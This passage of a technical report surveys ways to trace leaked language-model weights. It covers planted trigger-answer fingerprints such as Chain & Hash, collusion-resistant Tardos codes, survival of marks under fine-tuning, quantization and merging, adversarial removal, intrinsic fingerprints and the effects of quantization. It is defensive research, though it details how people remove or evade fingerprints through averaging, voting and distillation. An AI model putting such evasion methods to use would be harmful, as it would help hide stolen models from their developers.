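Convincing someone else is harder, because anyone can query a model, note a few odd answers and claim to have planted them. Russinovich and colleagues designed Chain & Hash to rule out such false claims. The developer fixes a list of questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". It runs each question, together with both complete lists, through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without computing it. The last byte of that number selects the answer.

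The developer therefore can't choose answers to suit a model it has already seen, and changing any question changes every answer. The probability of faking ten fingerprints by guessing is at most (1/256)<sup>10</sup>.

Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches out of ten as proof and put the false-positive rate at about 4.5 in 100,000. They assume that an unmarked model matches one time in a thousand, based on their measurements of unmarked models. Six out of ten looked weak under the earlier bound because that bound allows an unmarked model to match a third of the time. The one-in-a-thousand figure is more realistic, but it depends on the suspect model behaving like the ones they tested, whereas the earlier bound applies to any model.

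They also found that the operator's standing instructions to the model can make a fingerprint fail. They planted Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the default settings. All of them worked under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, but fewer than 10% did under an instruction to talk like a pirate. A different setting restored about 90%, although the model then seemed to follow instructions less reliably. Chain & Hash includes many such instructions in its training. With random strings as questions, the planted answers kept more than 99% of their strength under all seven instructions tested. With natural questions, the average was about 83%. Random strings are therefore more dependable, but they are also easier to filter.

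### When customers compare copies

The simplest way to trace a leak is to give each customer an entirely different set of fingerprints. This works if the leaker has only one copy, but it can fail if employees of two customers pool their copies and send every incoming prompt to both. If the prompt is one of the first customer's secret prompts, that customer's copy gives the planted answer and the other copy gives an ordinary one. The disagreement exposes the fingerprint, so the employees can return the ordinary answer or refuse to reply. With three or more copies, they can return the most common answer.

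Averaging the weights is even easier and produces a single model that needs no more compute to run than the original. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, tried this on image classifiers, giving each of 20 recipients a copy with its own secret images and planted labels. Averaging just two copies kept the classifier accurate but destroyed most of the planted responses. They also point out that one person can get two copies without an accomplice by signing up as two recipients.

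People with two copies can look for weight watermarks by comparing the files number by number. Guo and colleagues try to hide the marked positions by adding small, nearly harmless changes everywhere else. With one choice of settings, they could average up to eight copies of Llama3-8B and still detect all the contributors, but other settings gave different limits.

A blended copy may also point to an innocent customer, which is worse than pointing to nobody. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes this problem in sound recordings that carry a different hidden number for each user. The average of several recordings can decode to the number of someone who took no part. The paper also considers attackers who know the numbers and choose the mixture to frame a particular person. The same could presumably happen with model weights if a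 developer simply numbered its customers and trusted whatever number it decoded.

### Giving customers overlapping fingerprints

Nasery and colleagues deal with collusion by making the sets of fingerprints overlap. They assign each fingerprint to each copy at random with probability *p*, so any small group of customers will have some fingerprints in common. All of the group's copies give the same planted answers to the prompts for those shared fingerprints, so the customers can't detect them by comparing outputs.

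To trace a suspect model, the developer sends it the prompt from every fingerprint. Each time the model gives the planted answer, the developer adds a point to every customer whose copy contains that fingerprint. The developer then names the customer with the most points as a source.

In the experiment, 2,048 customers each had a copy, three of them colluded, and *p* was 0.243. The tracing identified a colluder almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy. The three colluders all hold a given fingerprint with probability 0.243³, about 1.4%, so they share about 29 of the 2,048. These 29 expose the colluders, because an innocent customer holds only about seven of them by chance.

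The colluders can make themselves harder to trace by deliberately giving some planted answers that only one of them holds. Innocent customers who hold the same fingerprints also gain points, which narrows the gap between their scores and the colluders' scores. Nasery and colleagues included this attack in the experiment, along with voting and refusal, and tracing still worked.

The number of fingerprints needed rises steeply with the number of colluding customers. To identify at least one member of any group of up to *K* colluders among *N* customers, with a probability of failure of at most *δ*, the proof requires a number of fingerprints proportional to 2<sup>*K*</sup>*K*<sup>*K*+1</sup>log(*N*/*δ*). Raising *K* from three to four multiplies that number by about 25, while raising *N* from 10 to 100 increases it by only about a third if *δ* is 1%.

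Nasery and colleagues think large groups of colluders are unlikely because running *K* copies side by side takes *K* times as much computation per answer. This is reasonable for colluders who compare answers, but it doesn't apply to those who average their copies' weights into one model. The proof also assumes that the group gives the planted answer whenever all its copies agree on it, and an averaged model may not do so.

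Chain & Hash deliberately gives each pair of copies at least two fingerprints in common, since two matches are enough to establish a claim. *N* customers make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the developer needs at least *N*(*N* − 1) fingerprints. The minimum is 90 for ten customers, with 18 in each copy, and 1,560 for forty, with 78 in each.

If nobody else holds a pair's two fingerprints, a match identifies both colluders. But fingerprints shared by pairs aren't enough against three colluders who refuse to answer whenever any of their copies disagree. The developer would need fingerprints shared by every group of three, and forty customers form 9,880 such groups.

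### Tardos codes

Tardos codes, first developed to trace pirated media, handle larger groups of colluding customers more efficiently. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González adapted them to neural networks that the developer can only query. Every copy responds to the same secret prompts, but the planted answers differ between customers. A customer's full list of answers is its codeword.

For each prompt, the developer secretly sets a probability for each possible answer, then uses those probabilities to pick every customer's answer at random. When it tests a suspect model, it updates every customer's score after each answer. If that answer had probability *p*, customers who were assigned it gain √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points and all others lose √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

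A match on a rare answer is therefore strong evidence. If only 10% of customers should have the answer, those who do gain 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. If 90% should have it, a match adds only a third of a point and a mismatch subtracts 3. An innocent customer's expected change is zero in both cases: 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, and 0.9 × ⅓ − 0.1 × 3 = 0. Innocent customers' scores fluctuate around zero, while colluders' scores tend to climb. The developer accuses a customer only when their score passes a threshold, which it sets according to the false-accusation rate it will tolerate.

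According to *ZK-Trace* (2026), the required codeword length grows in proportion to *c*² log(*N*/*ε*), where *c* is the number of colluders and *ε* is the target false-accusation rate. Doubling the colluders from three to six makes the code four times as long. Under Nasery and colleagues' formula, the same change multiplies the number of fingerprints by more than 27,000. Varying the probabilities between prompts helps, because even a large group of colluders will often share an answer that nearly every customer's copy gives.

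Tardos codes depend on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can produce only answers that at least one of their copies would give. This is reasonable for a film spliced together from several copies. It is less safe for neural networks, because the average of two networks that label an image "cat" and "dog" may label it "ship". Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González got Tardos codes to work in 2023 despite some violations of the assumption, but only with a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

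The effect of averaging is easier to predict when the developer can read the weights. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also gave each customer a separate mathematical direction and trained that customer's weights to point along it. If *c* customers average their copies equally, the averaged copy should register about 1/√*c* along each of their directions and about zero along everyone else's. With four colluders, it would register about 0.5 along each of their directions. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suggest using queries to catch one colluder, using that evidence to gain access to the weights, and then identifying the rest.

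### Training copies to withstand averaging

BlackCATT, which Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to make the marking assumption hold. It applies to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data and a central coordinator sends each a copy. The coordinator plants a different codeword in each copy and, during this process, simulates collusion by averaging the copy with up to five others, one at a time. It trains the copy so that each average gives one of the two planted labels instead of an unrelated one. It also adjusts the secret images so that small differences between copies are enough to separate the labels.

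BlackCATT used 250 secret images and 20 participants. At the end of training, the coordinator caught at least one member of every simulated pair of leakers. With one combination of network and image collection, it also caught at least one member of every group of five, but with another it missed 54% of such groups. Ordinary training identified single leakers about as well as BlackCATT but failed against groups.

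These were small image classifiers with 10 or 100 possible labels, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on language models. The method's coordinator also optimises the secret images across all the copies together, so a developer that signs up customers one at a time would probably have to do more training as new customers join. With Nasery and colleagues' random assignment, the developer can prepare each copy independently.

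Another option is to make copies that produce a broken model when colluding customers average them, as *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does for image generators. The vendor then doesn't need to trace the averaged model, though each colluder still has a working copy with its own mark.

### Issuing copies cheaply

In Russinovich and colleagues' tests, training a separate fingerprinted model for each customer took from about eight minutes to ten hours per copy on eight high-end chips. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a system that does almost all of the work in advance. It is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts.

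Each position in a customer's codeword has a secret trigger, such as a rare string of punctuation. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the router picks a particular expert, and that choice encodes the symbol at that position. The developer trains one small set of weight changes for every combination of position and symbol. With 16 positions and four possible symbols, there are 64 sets. Training them took 1.3 to 2.1 hours on one chip for the two models timed. To make a customer's copy, the developer adds the 16 sets that spell out its codeword, which takes a few seconds on a desktop computer. There are about 4.3 billion possible codewords.

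Liu and colleagues can read the codeword from a copy's file or from its answers to prompts. With the file, they identified the right customer every time among as many as 10,000 customers. From text answers alone, using 128 prompts per copy, they recovered 234 of 240 codewords completely. Whoever runs the copy could filter out prompts with strange punctuation, but that wouldn't hide the changes in the weights.

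The marked models kept about 97% of their accuracy on average across four tasks, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on a reading test fell from 45.7 to 38.3. The paper describes the loss of quality as negligible, but customers paying for a frontier model would notice a drop as large as DeepSeek-V2-Lite's.

PPMoE assigns Tardos-style codewords. Liu and colleagues tested it by averaging the copies held by groups of up to 100 colluders. They had access to the resulting file when they tried to identify the colluders. The table gives the largest group size at which they identified at least one colluder in every trial.

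| Positions × symbols | Sets to train | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 4 | 32 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 × 4 | 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 × 4 | 128 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 × 16 | 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

Tracing gets harder as the number of customers grows because different groups of customers can produce the same blend of symbols. When the evidence fits more than one group, the system identifies nobody, which protects innocent customers but lets some colluders escape.

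Early-access programmes have only tens of customers, so even the 64-set version should cover any plausible conspiracy to average copies. Copies are also easy enough to make that a developer could give a separate one to each administrator instead of each company, and so narrow a leak down to a person. Forty customers with three administrators each would need 120 copies. But three colleagues in the same office could compare their copies and collude far more easily than employees of three rival companies.

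## Do the marks survive what a recipient does to the file?

A leaked model has often changed by the time its developer finds it. Miqu, for example, appeared online in quantized form. Most research on whether marks survive covers four ordinary changes: fine-tuning, quantization, merging and pruning. Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero so that the model takes less computation to run.

The tests of planted marks described here mostly use small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Nearly all measure only whether a developer can still recognise its own model. Telling forty customers' copies apart is harder, so a mark that fails these tests won't identify a customer either.

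### Fine-tuning

Some of the worst results come from Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*. They planted several kinds of fingerprint in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each model on three public datasets of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. Before fine-tuning, models marked with Chain & Hash gave 90% to 100% of the planted answers. Afterwards they gave none in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and 10% in the ninth. An honest customer's ordinary fine-tuning could therefore remove this fingerprint.

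Xu and colleagues' own scheme, also called KinGuard, trains a model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families, then checks how well a suspect model can continue them. They report success rates of 62% to 100% after fine-tuning, but these aren't comparable with the Chain & Hash figures, which give the share of planted answers the model still produces. KinGuard's rate is the probability that a secret text scores higher than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%, so 62% is weak evidence that the mark survived.

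Fingerprints can also fade. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) picked 100 questions that a model answered confidently and trained it to stop giving those answers, so that the missing answers serve as the fingerprint. Further fine-tuning of the marked Mistral-7B on ordinary chat data brought the answers back. The share of questions that still showed the mark fell from 100% to 82% after 1,000 training steps, 55% after 5,000 and 18% after 20,000. One remedy the researchers suggest is to refresh the mark periodically, but a developer can't do that to a file it has already handed over.

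Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, report much better survival. Their system is meant for issuing many copies. A separate network takes a description of a fingerprint, such as a trigger and a customer's ID, and directly produces the weight changes that plant it. They tested 15 models, fine-tuning ten marked copies of each for three passes over general instructions or medical conversations. At least nine of the ten copies kept the mark in every test.

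Their definition of success is generous, though. They collected 100 answers with the trigger and 100 without it, and counted the mark as present if the two sets differed significantly in how closely they resembled the planted text. This shows that the trigger still affects the model's answers. It doesn't show that the model still gives the right customer's ID, which a developer needs to trace a leak. They also left out rival schemes, calling a direct comparison "unfair and meaningless" because their system has to produce fingerprints it was never trained on.

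### Spreading the mark over thousands of words

A planted answer is easy to lose because it depends on the model remembering one exact response. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) use a statistical bias instead. They train the model to favour a secret, constantly changing subset of tokens, but only when it writes about a chosen subject or in a chosen language (French in their main experiments). To check a suspect model, the developer sends it 1,000 ordinary French prompts and counts the favoured tokens in the answers. The researchers estimate that this check costs about $0.20 at GPT-5's prices.

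The test compares that count with what chance would produce. In its simplest form, it is

z = (*G* − *γL*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*L*)

where *L* is the number of tokens in the answers, *G* is the number of favoured ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that the secret key favours at each step, here 25%. Suppose fine-tuning has nearly erased the bias, so that 26% of tokens are favoured ones instead of 25%. A single answer of 200 tokens would contain about two extra favoured tokens, for a *z* of 0.3, which looks like chance. A thousand such answers would contain about 2,000 extra, for a *z* of about 10, which would practically never happen by chance. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the detector ignores repeated phrases. A very faint signal can still be conclusive if the developer collects enough text.

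Gloaguen and colleagues detected their mark in every run on three models, under 25 ordinary conditions and five chosen to be hard on their scheme. Two of those five involved fine-tuning on French conversations, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. They also ran two older schemes through the same tests. The scheme from Nasery and colleagues plants fingerprints by the thousand, and these disappeared in 17 of 18 combinations of model and general fine-tuning, perhaps partly because of the scheme's precautions to protect the model's quality. Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains a model to answer eight strings of random characters with the same secret reply, was fully reliable in only one of the 18.

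The first tests missed the watermark's damage to the model's French writing. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, rebuilt the marked Llama-3.1-8B and had it write stories in French. Its accuracy on French benchmark questions had barely fallen, from 64% to 61%, but many of those questions are multiple choice and so did not reveal the damage. An AI judge's average score for the stories fell from 7.76 out of 10 to 3.73, a drop that a customer with French-speaking staff would probably have complained about. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. Hwang and colleagues also found that the original paper had reported a different quantity as perplexity.

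Weakening the bias helped only partly. At half the original strength, perplexity was still more than double that of the unmarked model, and at a quarter the mark was no longer reliably detectable. Hwang and colleagues therefore favoured a secret token only when the model already scored it almost as high as its top token, so the substitution did little harm. With two such settings, perplexity stayed within 4% of the unmarked model's, compared with increases of 11% and 25% when they applied an equally strong bias to randomly chosen tokens. The selective version remained detectable after quantization, pruning and fine-tuning on French conversations.

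This is probably the most promising kind of mark for a customer who will fine-tune the model. But these experiments tested only whether one mark was present, not which of many marks it was. A developer would have to give each customer a different secret key and check that it can still tell the keys apart, including after two customers merge their copies.

### Quantization and pruning

A careless insider is most likely to quantize the model, and most marks seem to survive that. *FPEdit* (2025), which makes fingerprints by editing a small part of the weights, reports near-perfect survival at 8 and 4 bits. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 94% to 100% of fingerprints passed at 8 bits, almost the same as before quantization. Gloaguen and colleagues found that all three schemes they compared survived at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints survived in the smallest of three models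 but failed in every run on the second and in four of five runs on the third. A developer that expects customers to run the model at 4 bits should test the mark at 4 bits.

Pruning does more damage. After Gloaguen and colleagues removed half of the weights, neither of the older schemes worked on any of the three models, though their own watermark did. *CTCC* (2025) also reports large losses for most of the older schemes it compares. But *EverTracer* (2025) reports that Chain & Hash held up fairly consistently under four kinds of pruning. If that is right, Chain & Hash is one of the better schemes against pruning, even though fine-tuning erased it almost completely in the KinGuard tests, so a developer can't rank schemes by a single measure of sturdiness.

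### Merging

How well a mark survives a merge depends on the marked model's share of the mixture and the merging method. *FPEdit* describes merging a marked Llama 2 with Meta's chat version of the same model. The fingerprints worked 99% to 100% of the time when the marked model made up at least 80% of the mixture, but only 58% of the time when it made up 70%.

In *ForgetMark*, Xu and colleagues report similar tests on Mistral-7B. With task arithmetic, which adds together the changes that training made to each model, Chain & Hash kept 70% of its answers when the marked model made up 70% of the mixture, and 10% when it made up 60%. With TIES, which first drops small changes and settles conflicts between the rest, it kept only 10% even when the marked model made up 90%. Instructional Fingerprinting kept at least 87.5% of its answers in an equal mixture with either method.

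In its own paper, ForgetMark scored 100% after a TIES merge even when only a tenth of the mixture came from the marked model. This result is a little suspicious because ForgetMark looks for answers the model fails to give, and a model damaged by a bad merge might also fail to give them.

Merging two customers' copies poses a different problem because both carry marks. *ZK-Trace* describes an experiment that stored each recipient's code inside small classifiers that detect interference with satellite navigation. The system traced all 160 unmixed copies and 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies, and never attributed a copy to an innocent recipient. These rates may not hold for a language model thousands of times larger, but the result suggests that a code designed to withstand ordinary averaging can survive it.

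### Why the tests disagree

Authors usually test rival schemes under conditions they choose themselves, and the same scheme can look very different from one paper to the next. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compared their method with Chain & Hash on 48 cases that mixed several kinds of change. They got the secret answers 58.3% of the time. Set beside the other tests, that gives:

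| Test of Chain & Hash | Change to the model | Planted answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (KinGuard) | Fine-tuning, nine combinations | 0% in eight, 10% in one |
| Xu and colleagues (ForgetMark) | 70:30 merge, task arithmetic | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues (ForgetMark) | 70:30 merge, TIES | 10% |
| Xu and Sheng | Quantization, fine-tuning, merging and others | 58.3% on average |

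These figures don't strictly contradict one another, since an average that includes quantization should be higher than one for fine-tuning alone. Other disagreements are harder to explain. Merging rapidly erased Instructional Fingerprinting in the KinGuard tests, but the fingerprint survived quite heavy merging in the ForgetMark tests. The two papers have the same lead author, Zhenhua Xu, but one merged Llama 2 with a mathematics model and the other merged Mistral with its own chat version. The choice of model to merge with may explain the difference.

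ProFlingo searches for odd prompts that already produce telltale answers from an unmodified model, and its results differ just as widely. In the KinGuard tests, it kept 74% to 100% of its answers after fine-tuning of Llama 2. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, tested it on six published models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2, where it scored 14% to 52%. The published models are probably a better guide to what customers will do, because people trained them for their own purposes.

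The semantically conditioned watermark also lost its perfect record when a rival group tested it. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) failed to detect it in Llama-3.2-3B, a model Gloaguen and colleagues hadn't used, under two settings that make the model's choice of words less random. The failure makes sense, since a bias among plausible words shows up less when the model nearly always picks its first choice.

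Some comparisons involve no new tests. *SELF* (2025), for example, takes the scores for competing methods from an earlier paper. This avoids testing a badly tuned copy of a competing method, but it carries over any mistakes in the earlier tests.

Papers even define detection differently. Gloaguen and colleagues counted Instructional Fingerprinting as present if one of its eight prompts worked, while the KinGuard figures are the share of prompts that worked. A developer choosing a scheme would do better to ignore the published rankings and test whether marks in its own model survive the changes it expects customers to make.

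### Someone who wants the mark gone

Ordinary changes damage a mark by accident, but an adversary can also bypass one deliberately. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on ten recent schemes. The attacks succeeded every time against eight schemes, 94% of the time against a ninth and 65% of the time against the tenth, while the model stayed useful.

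The adversary in that study runs the stolen model on its own machines and knows how the scheme works, but not the secret prompts. This fairly describes a determined insider, or a company that buys a copy from one. Fingerprints might still catch such an adversary if they get lazy, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. Chain & Hash and Nasery and colleagues' own earlier scheme were among the eight that failed completely, so planting thousands of fingerprints doesn't solve the problem. The result matters much less for a careless insider.

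The study covers only marks that a developer reads by sending queries. If the insider posts the file publicly, the developer can also look for weight watermarks, but a determined insider can attack those too. *ZK-Trace* reports that distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one, removed every weight watermark tested. For a large language model, the imitation might well be worse than the original, and distillation would take much more computing power and expertise than copying a file. That puts it beyond many insiders acting alone, but not beyond a well-funded buyer.

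Several sturdier designs have appeared since. One is a version of the watermark by Hwang and colleagues, including Nasery and Sewoong Oh, who both worked on the ten-scheme study. But the team tested it only against ordinary changes.

Sun and colleagues went further with a scheme called PROSE. They choose a field, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, and train the model to build its concluding sentences around a private set of grammatical patterns. A reworded sentence still fits a pattern as long as the relations between its parts stay the same. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 ordinary questions in that field and claims the model as its own if more than 22 of the conclusions fit the patterns. They calculate that an unmarked model would pass at most once in a thousand tests.

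PROSE passed in all 57 combinations of model and condition, including fine-tuning, quantization, pruning, and adversaries who rewrote the prompts or the answers. The mark even carried over to a new model trained to imitate the marked one when only 5% of the training examples came from the chosen field. This is the best published result against deliberate attacks, but Sun and colleagues chose the attacks themselves and the adversary didn't know the private patterns, so an attack by a rival group would be a better test.

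Fingerprints are much harder to evade when their details are secret. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a scheme that recognises a model by its preferences between pairs of words. An attacker who knew all the scheme's secrets could evade it completely, but nearly all the copies remained detectable when the attacker knew only the general method. A developer should therefore keep its fingerprints secret from most of its own staff as well as from customers.

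A determined insider also can't easily tell whether an attack has worked. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that colluding recipients of image classifiers couldn't reliably estimate their chance of being caught, even when tracing had become harder. The same should hold for a language model with a secret mark. Someone who removes one mark may still hesitate to publish the model because there could be a second.

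### What family resemblance adds

If every planted mark is gone, a developer may still be able to show that the file is its own by using an intrinsic fingerprint, which uses features the model acquired in ordinary training. Because nothing has to be planted, this also works on a model that was stolen before it was marked.

To use AttnDiff, for example, the developer writes 60 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". In a language model, attention determines how much each word draws on the words before it. For each pair, AttnDiff records how the changed word shifts attention throughout the model. The developer then compares the pattern of shifts across all 60 pairs in the suspect model with the pattern in the original, which gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

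Zhang and colleagues found that these patterns survive extensive further training. Llemma, a mathematics model built from Llama 2 with about 700 billion tokens of extra training, still scored 0.986 for similarity to Llama 2. Models from unrelated families scored below 0.22, and models made by merging weights scored at least 0.95 against each of their parents. An older method that compares the weights directly gave Llemma only about 0.51. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a newer method whose scores are also close to 1 after fine-tuning and remain stable under pruning.

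Xu and Sheng identify a model's family from how it reacts to harmful requests. They take its average internal state on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and compare the resulting direction between models. This matched all 76 modified models they tested to the right one of six families. They chose the modified models from the most popular ones on Hugging Face, so the test reflects what people really do to models.

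The method is weaker on drastically changed models. Similarity fell to about 0.5 for models stripped of their safety training, and to about 0.3 between a pruned model and other descendants of Llama 3.1. Unrelated models scored close to zero, so even these figures suggest a relationship. People often remove the safeguards from models they redistribute, so a developer would probably see scores like these in practice.

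Intrinsic fingerprints establish that a model has leaked, which is useful when someone uploads it under a new name and denies where it came from. They don't identify whose copy leaked. If a developer gives forty customers nearly identical copies of one model, all forty will match the leaked file about equally well, so the developer still needs a planted mark to identify the customer.

Shared ancestry can also make a match ambiguous. Mistral built Miqu by retraining Llama 2, so a test of this kind would quite likely have matched the leaked file to Meta's model as well as to Mistral's. And most of these tests require the suspect model's weights, so they don't help against someone who offers the model only through an API.

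### What a detected mark proves

Suppose a developer downloads a leaked file and finds customer 17's mark in it, with a negligible chance that the match is a coincidence. The developer can conclude that the file descends from the copy it made for customer 17, but it can't yet tell who leaked it.

The mark can't show which person with access at the customer leaked the file, or whether a hacker stole it. Access logs could, if they record every read and copy of the weights, each administrator has a separate login, and no administrator can edit the logs. A log entry alone may prove little, because administrators read the file for legitimate reasons. A large outgoing transfer or a newly attached drive at the same time would be much stronger evidence. Signs of an intrusion would suggest a hacker instead.

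The developer is also a suspect, because it made the marked copy and may have kept a duplicate that one of its employees could have leaked. *ZK-Trace* states that its system can't tell whether a copy leaked from the server that issued it or from the recipient. If three administrators at customer 17 and five engineers at the developer could all read the copy, the mark leaves eight suspects, and the customer's lawyer will point out that five of them work for the developer.

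To rule out its own staff as the source of a leak, the developer needs the same kind of access logs for its store of marked copies, preferably held by someone outside the team that runs the store. It also needs logs of the marking software, since an employee who could produce a second copy with customer 17's mark could leak it without accessing the stored one. Deleting each marked copy after delivery would reduce the access the developer has to account for. A signed receipt from the customer, with a cryptographic hash of the file, would prove which copy the customer received.

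A customer may also suspect the developer of changing its records after the leak to shift the blame. The system in *ZK-Trace* guards against this by committing to the list of recipients' codes in advance. The developer can do the same by depositing a hash of the list with a third party before it delivers anything. When the developer later reveals the list, anyone can check it against the hash.

A mark alone also isn't enough to settle a dispute over who owns the model, because someone could plant a fingerprint in a model they had downloaded and then claim to have made it. Gloaguen and colleagues expect a court to want further evidence, such as records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills. A real developer should have all of these.

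Failing to find a mark proves even less, because the customer may have erased it by ordinary fine-tuning or the leaker may have removed it on purpose. A company that uses a stolen model only internally may never give the developer a file to inspect or an API to query, and without either, even a durable mark can't reveal the leak. The evidence would have to come from a record of the file leaving the customer's network or from someone at the company who decides to talk.

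## Does a quantized or altered copy limit what a leak gives away?

Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as quantized, and a developer could quantize a customer's copy on purpose. A leak would then give away a slightly worse model that is harder to train further, and the developer would keep the better version. How much this protects the developer depends on how much information quantization destroys.

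### What rounding destroys

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes one common scheme, in which these values are the whole numbers from −8 to 7 and each block of 32 weights shares one scale. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to get a code. To run the model, it multiplies each code by the scale.

Suppose a block had only four weights: 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. A scale of 0.50/7, or about 0.0714, gives −0.50, the largest in magnitude, a code of −7.

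| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.14 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.50 |
| 0.33 | 4.62 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.07 |

Anyone with the quantized file can save the restored weights in a 16-bit format, and software that expects a 16-bit model will open it. But the conversion doesn't recover the lost precision. The first weight is now 0.14 instead of 0.12, because any weight between about 0.107 and 0.179 would have received the code 2, and the file doesn't record the original value. A developer that distributes only quantized copies therefore withholds the full precision of the original weights.

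A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat bigger, because they also contain the scales and usually keep some weights at higher precision. The 4-bit version of Miqu in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* is 41.4 gigabytes, or about 4.8 bits per weight. The 5-bit version is 48.8 gigabytes.

### How much worse the model gets

Kurt quantized Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 13 ways and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. These are five of the results:

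| Format | Reduction in file size | Average score | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | None | 69.47 | 77.63 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 47% | 69.41 | 77.48 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 64% | 69.36 | 78.54 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 69% | 69.15 | 77.41 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 77% | 65.49 | 68.31 |

The largest of the leaked Miqu files was in the 5-bit format listed here, which lowered Llama's average score by about a tenth of a point. The 5-bit Llama scored higher than the original at mathematics, probably by chance. Only the 3-bit version scored clearly worse than the original.

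Other models show a similar pattern. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published results for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 8-bit versions scored within 0.77 points of the 16-bit ones, and versions with 4-bit integer weights lost 0.43 to 1.43 points. Two of the 4-bit versions lost about 4 points on school mathematics.

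Kadvani and colleagues warn that many such differences are small enough to be due to chance. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that solves 88% of the 1,319 mathematics problems, that is about 0.9 points, so a loss of 4 points is probably real, but a loss of 1 point could be chance.

Much larger models also seem to tolerate quantization. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations that Kurtic and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion weights. One 8-bit format caused no measurable loss, another caused a loss of 1% to 3%, and 4-bit weights performed about as well as 8-bit ones in many uses.

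The results in medicine are less reassuring. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports negligible losses at 8 bits for five models, but losses at 4 bits could be substantial, depending on the model. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits, which means it made about two-thirds more mistakes.

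The same study found that at 8 bits, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell to 65.1% and a related model's fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. Since 8 bits preserve more precision than 4, the 8-bit method probably didn't suit these models. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also found large differences between methods. One 4-bit method often kept accuracy within 2.5% or 5% of full precision, while five others caused substantial drops on most tasks.

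If the developer quantizes the model carefully, the customer may hardly notice the difference, but then a leaked copy gives away almost as much as the original would. The developer could deliberately choose a method that reduces performance more, but a copy that is good enough for a customer's business is likely to be good enough for whoever obtains it after a leak.

### Training a quantized model further

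A quantized model would plausibly be hard to fine-tune, because training makes many tiny adjustments and codes can change only in whole steps. If training raised the first restored weight in the example from 0.143 to 0.153 and the software then rounded it again, its code would still be 2 and the change would be lost.

QLoRA, a widely used version of LoRA, avoids this problem by leaving the 4-bit weights unchanged and training only the small add-on, or adapter, at 16 bits. According to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), QLoRA's inventors reported fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory, with results as good as 16-bit training.

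More recent tests mostly show similar results. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the small model phi-1.5 scored 74.69 after QLoRA and 74.80 after the equivalent 16-bit training. The gap was wider on Llama-3.2-3B, where the 4-bit methods scored 81.7 to 83.5, compared with 84.0 at 16 bits.

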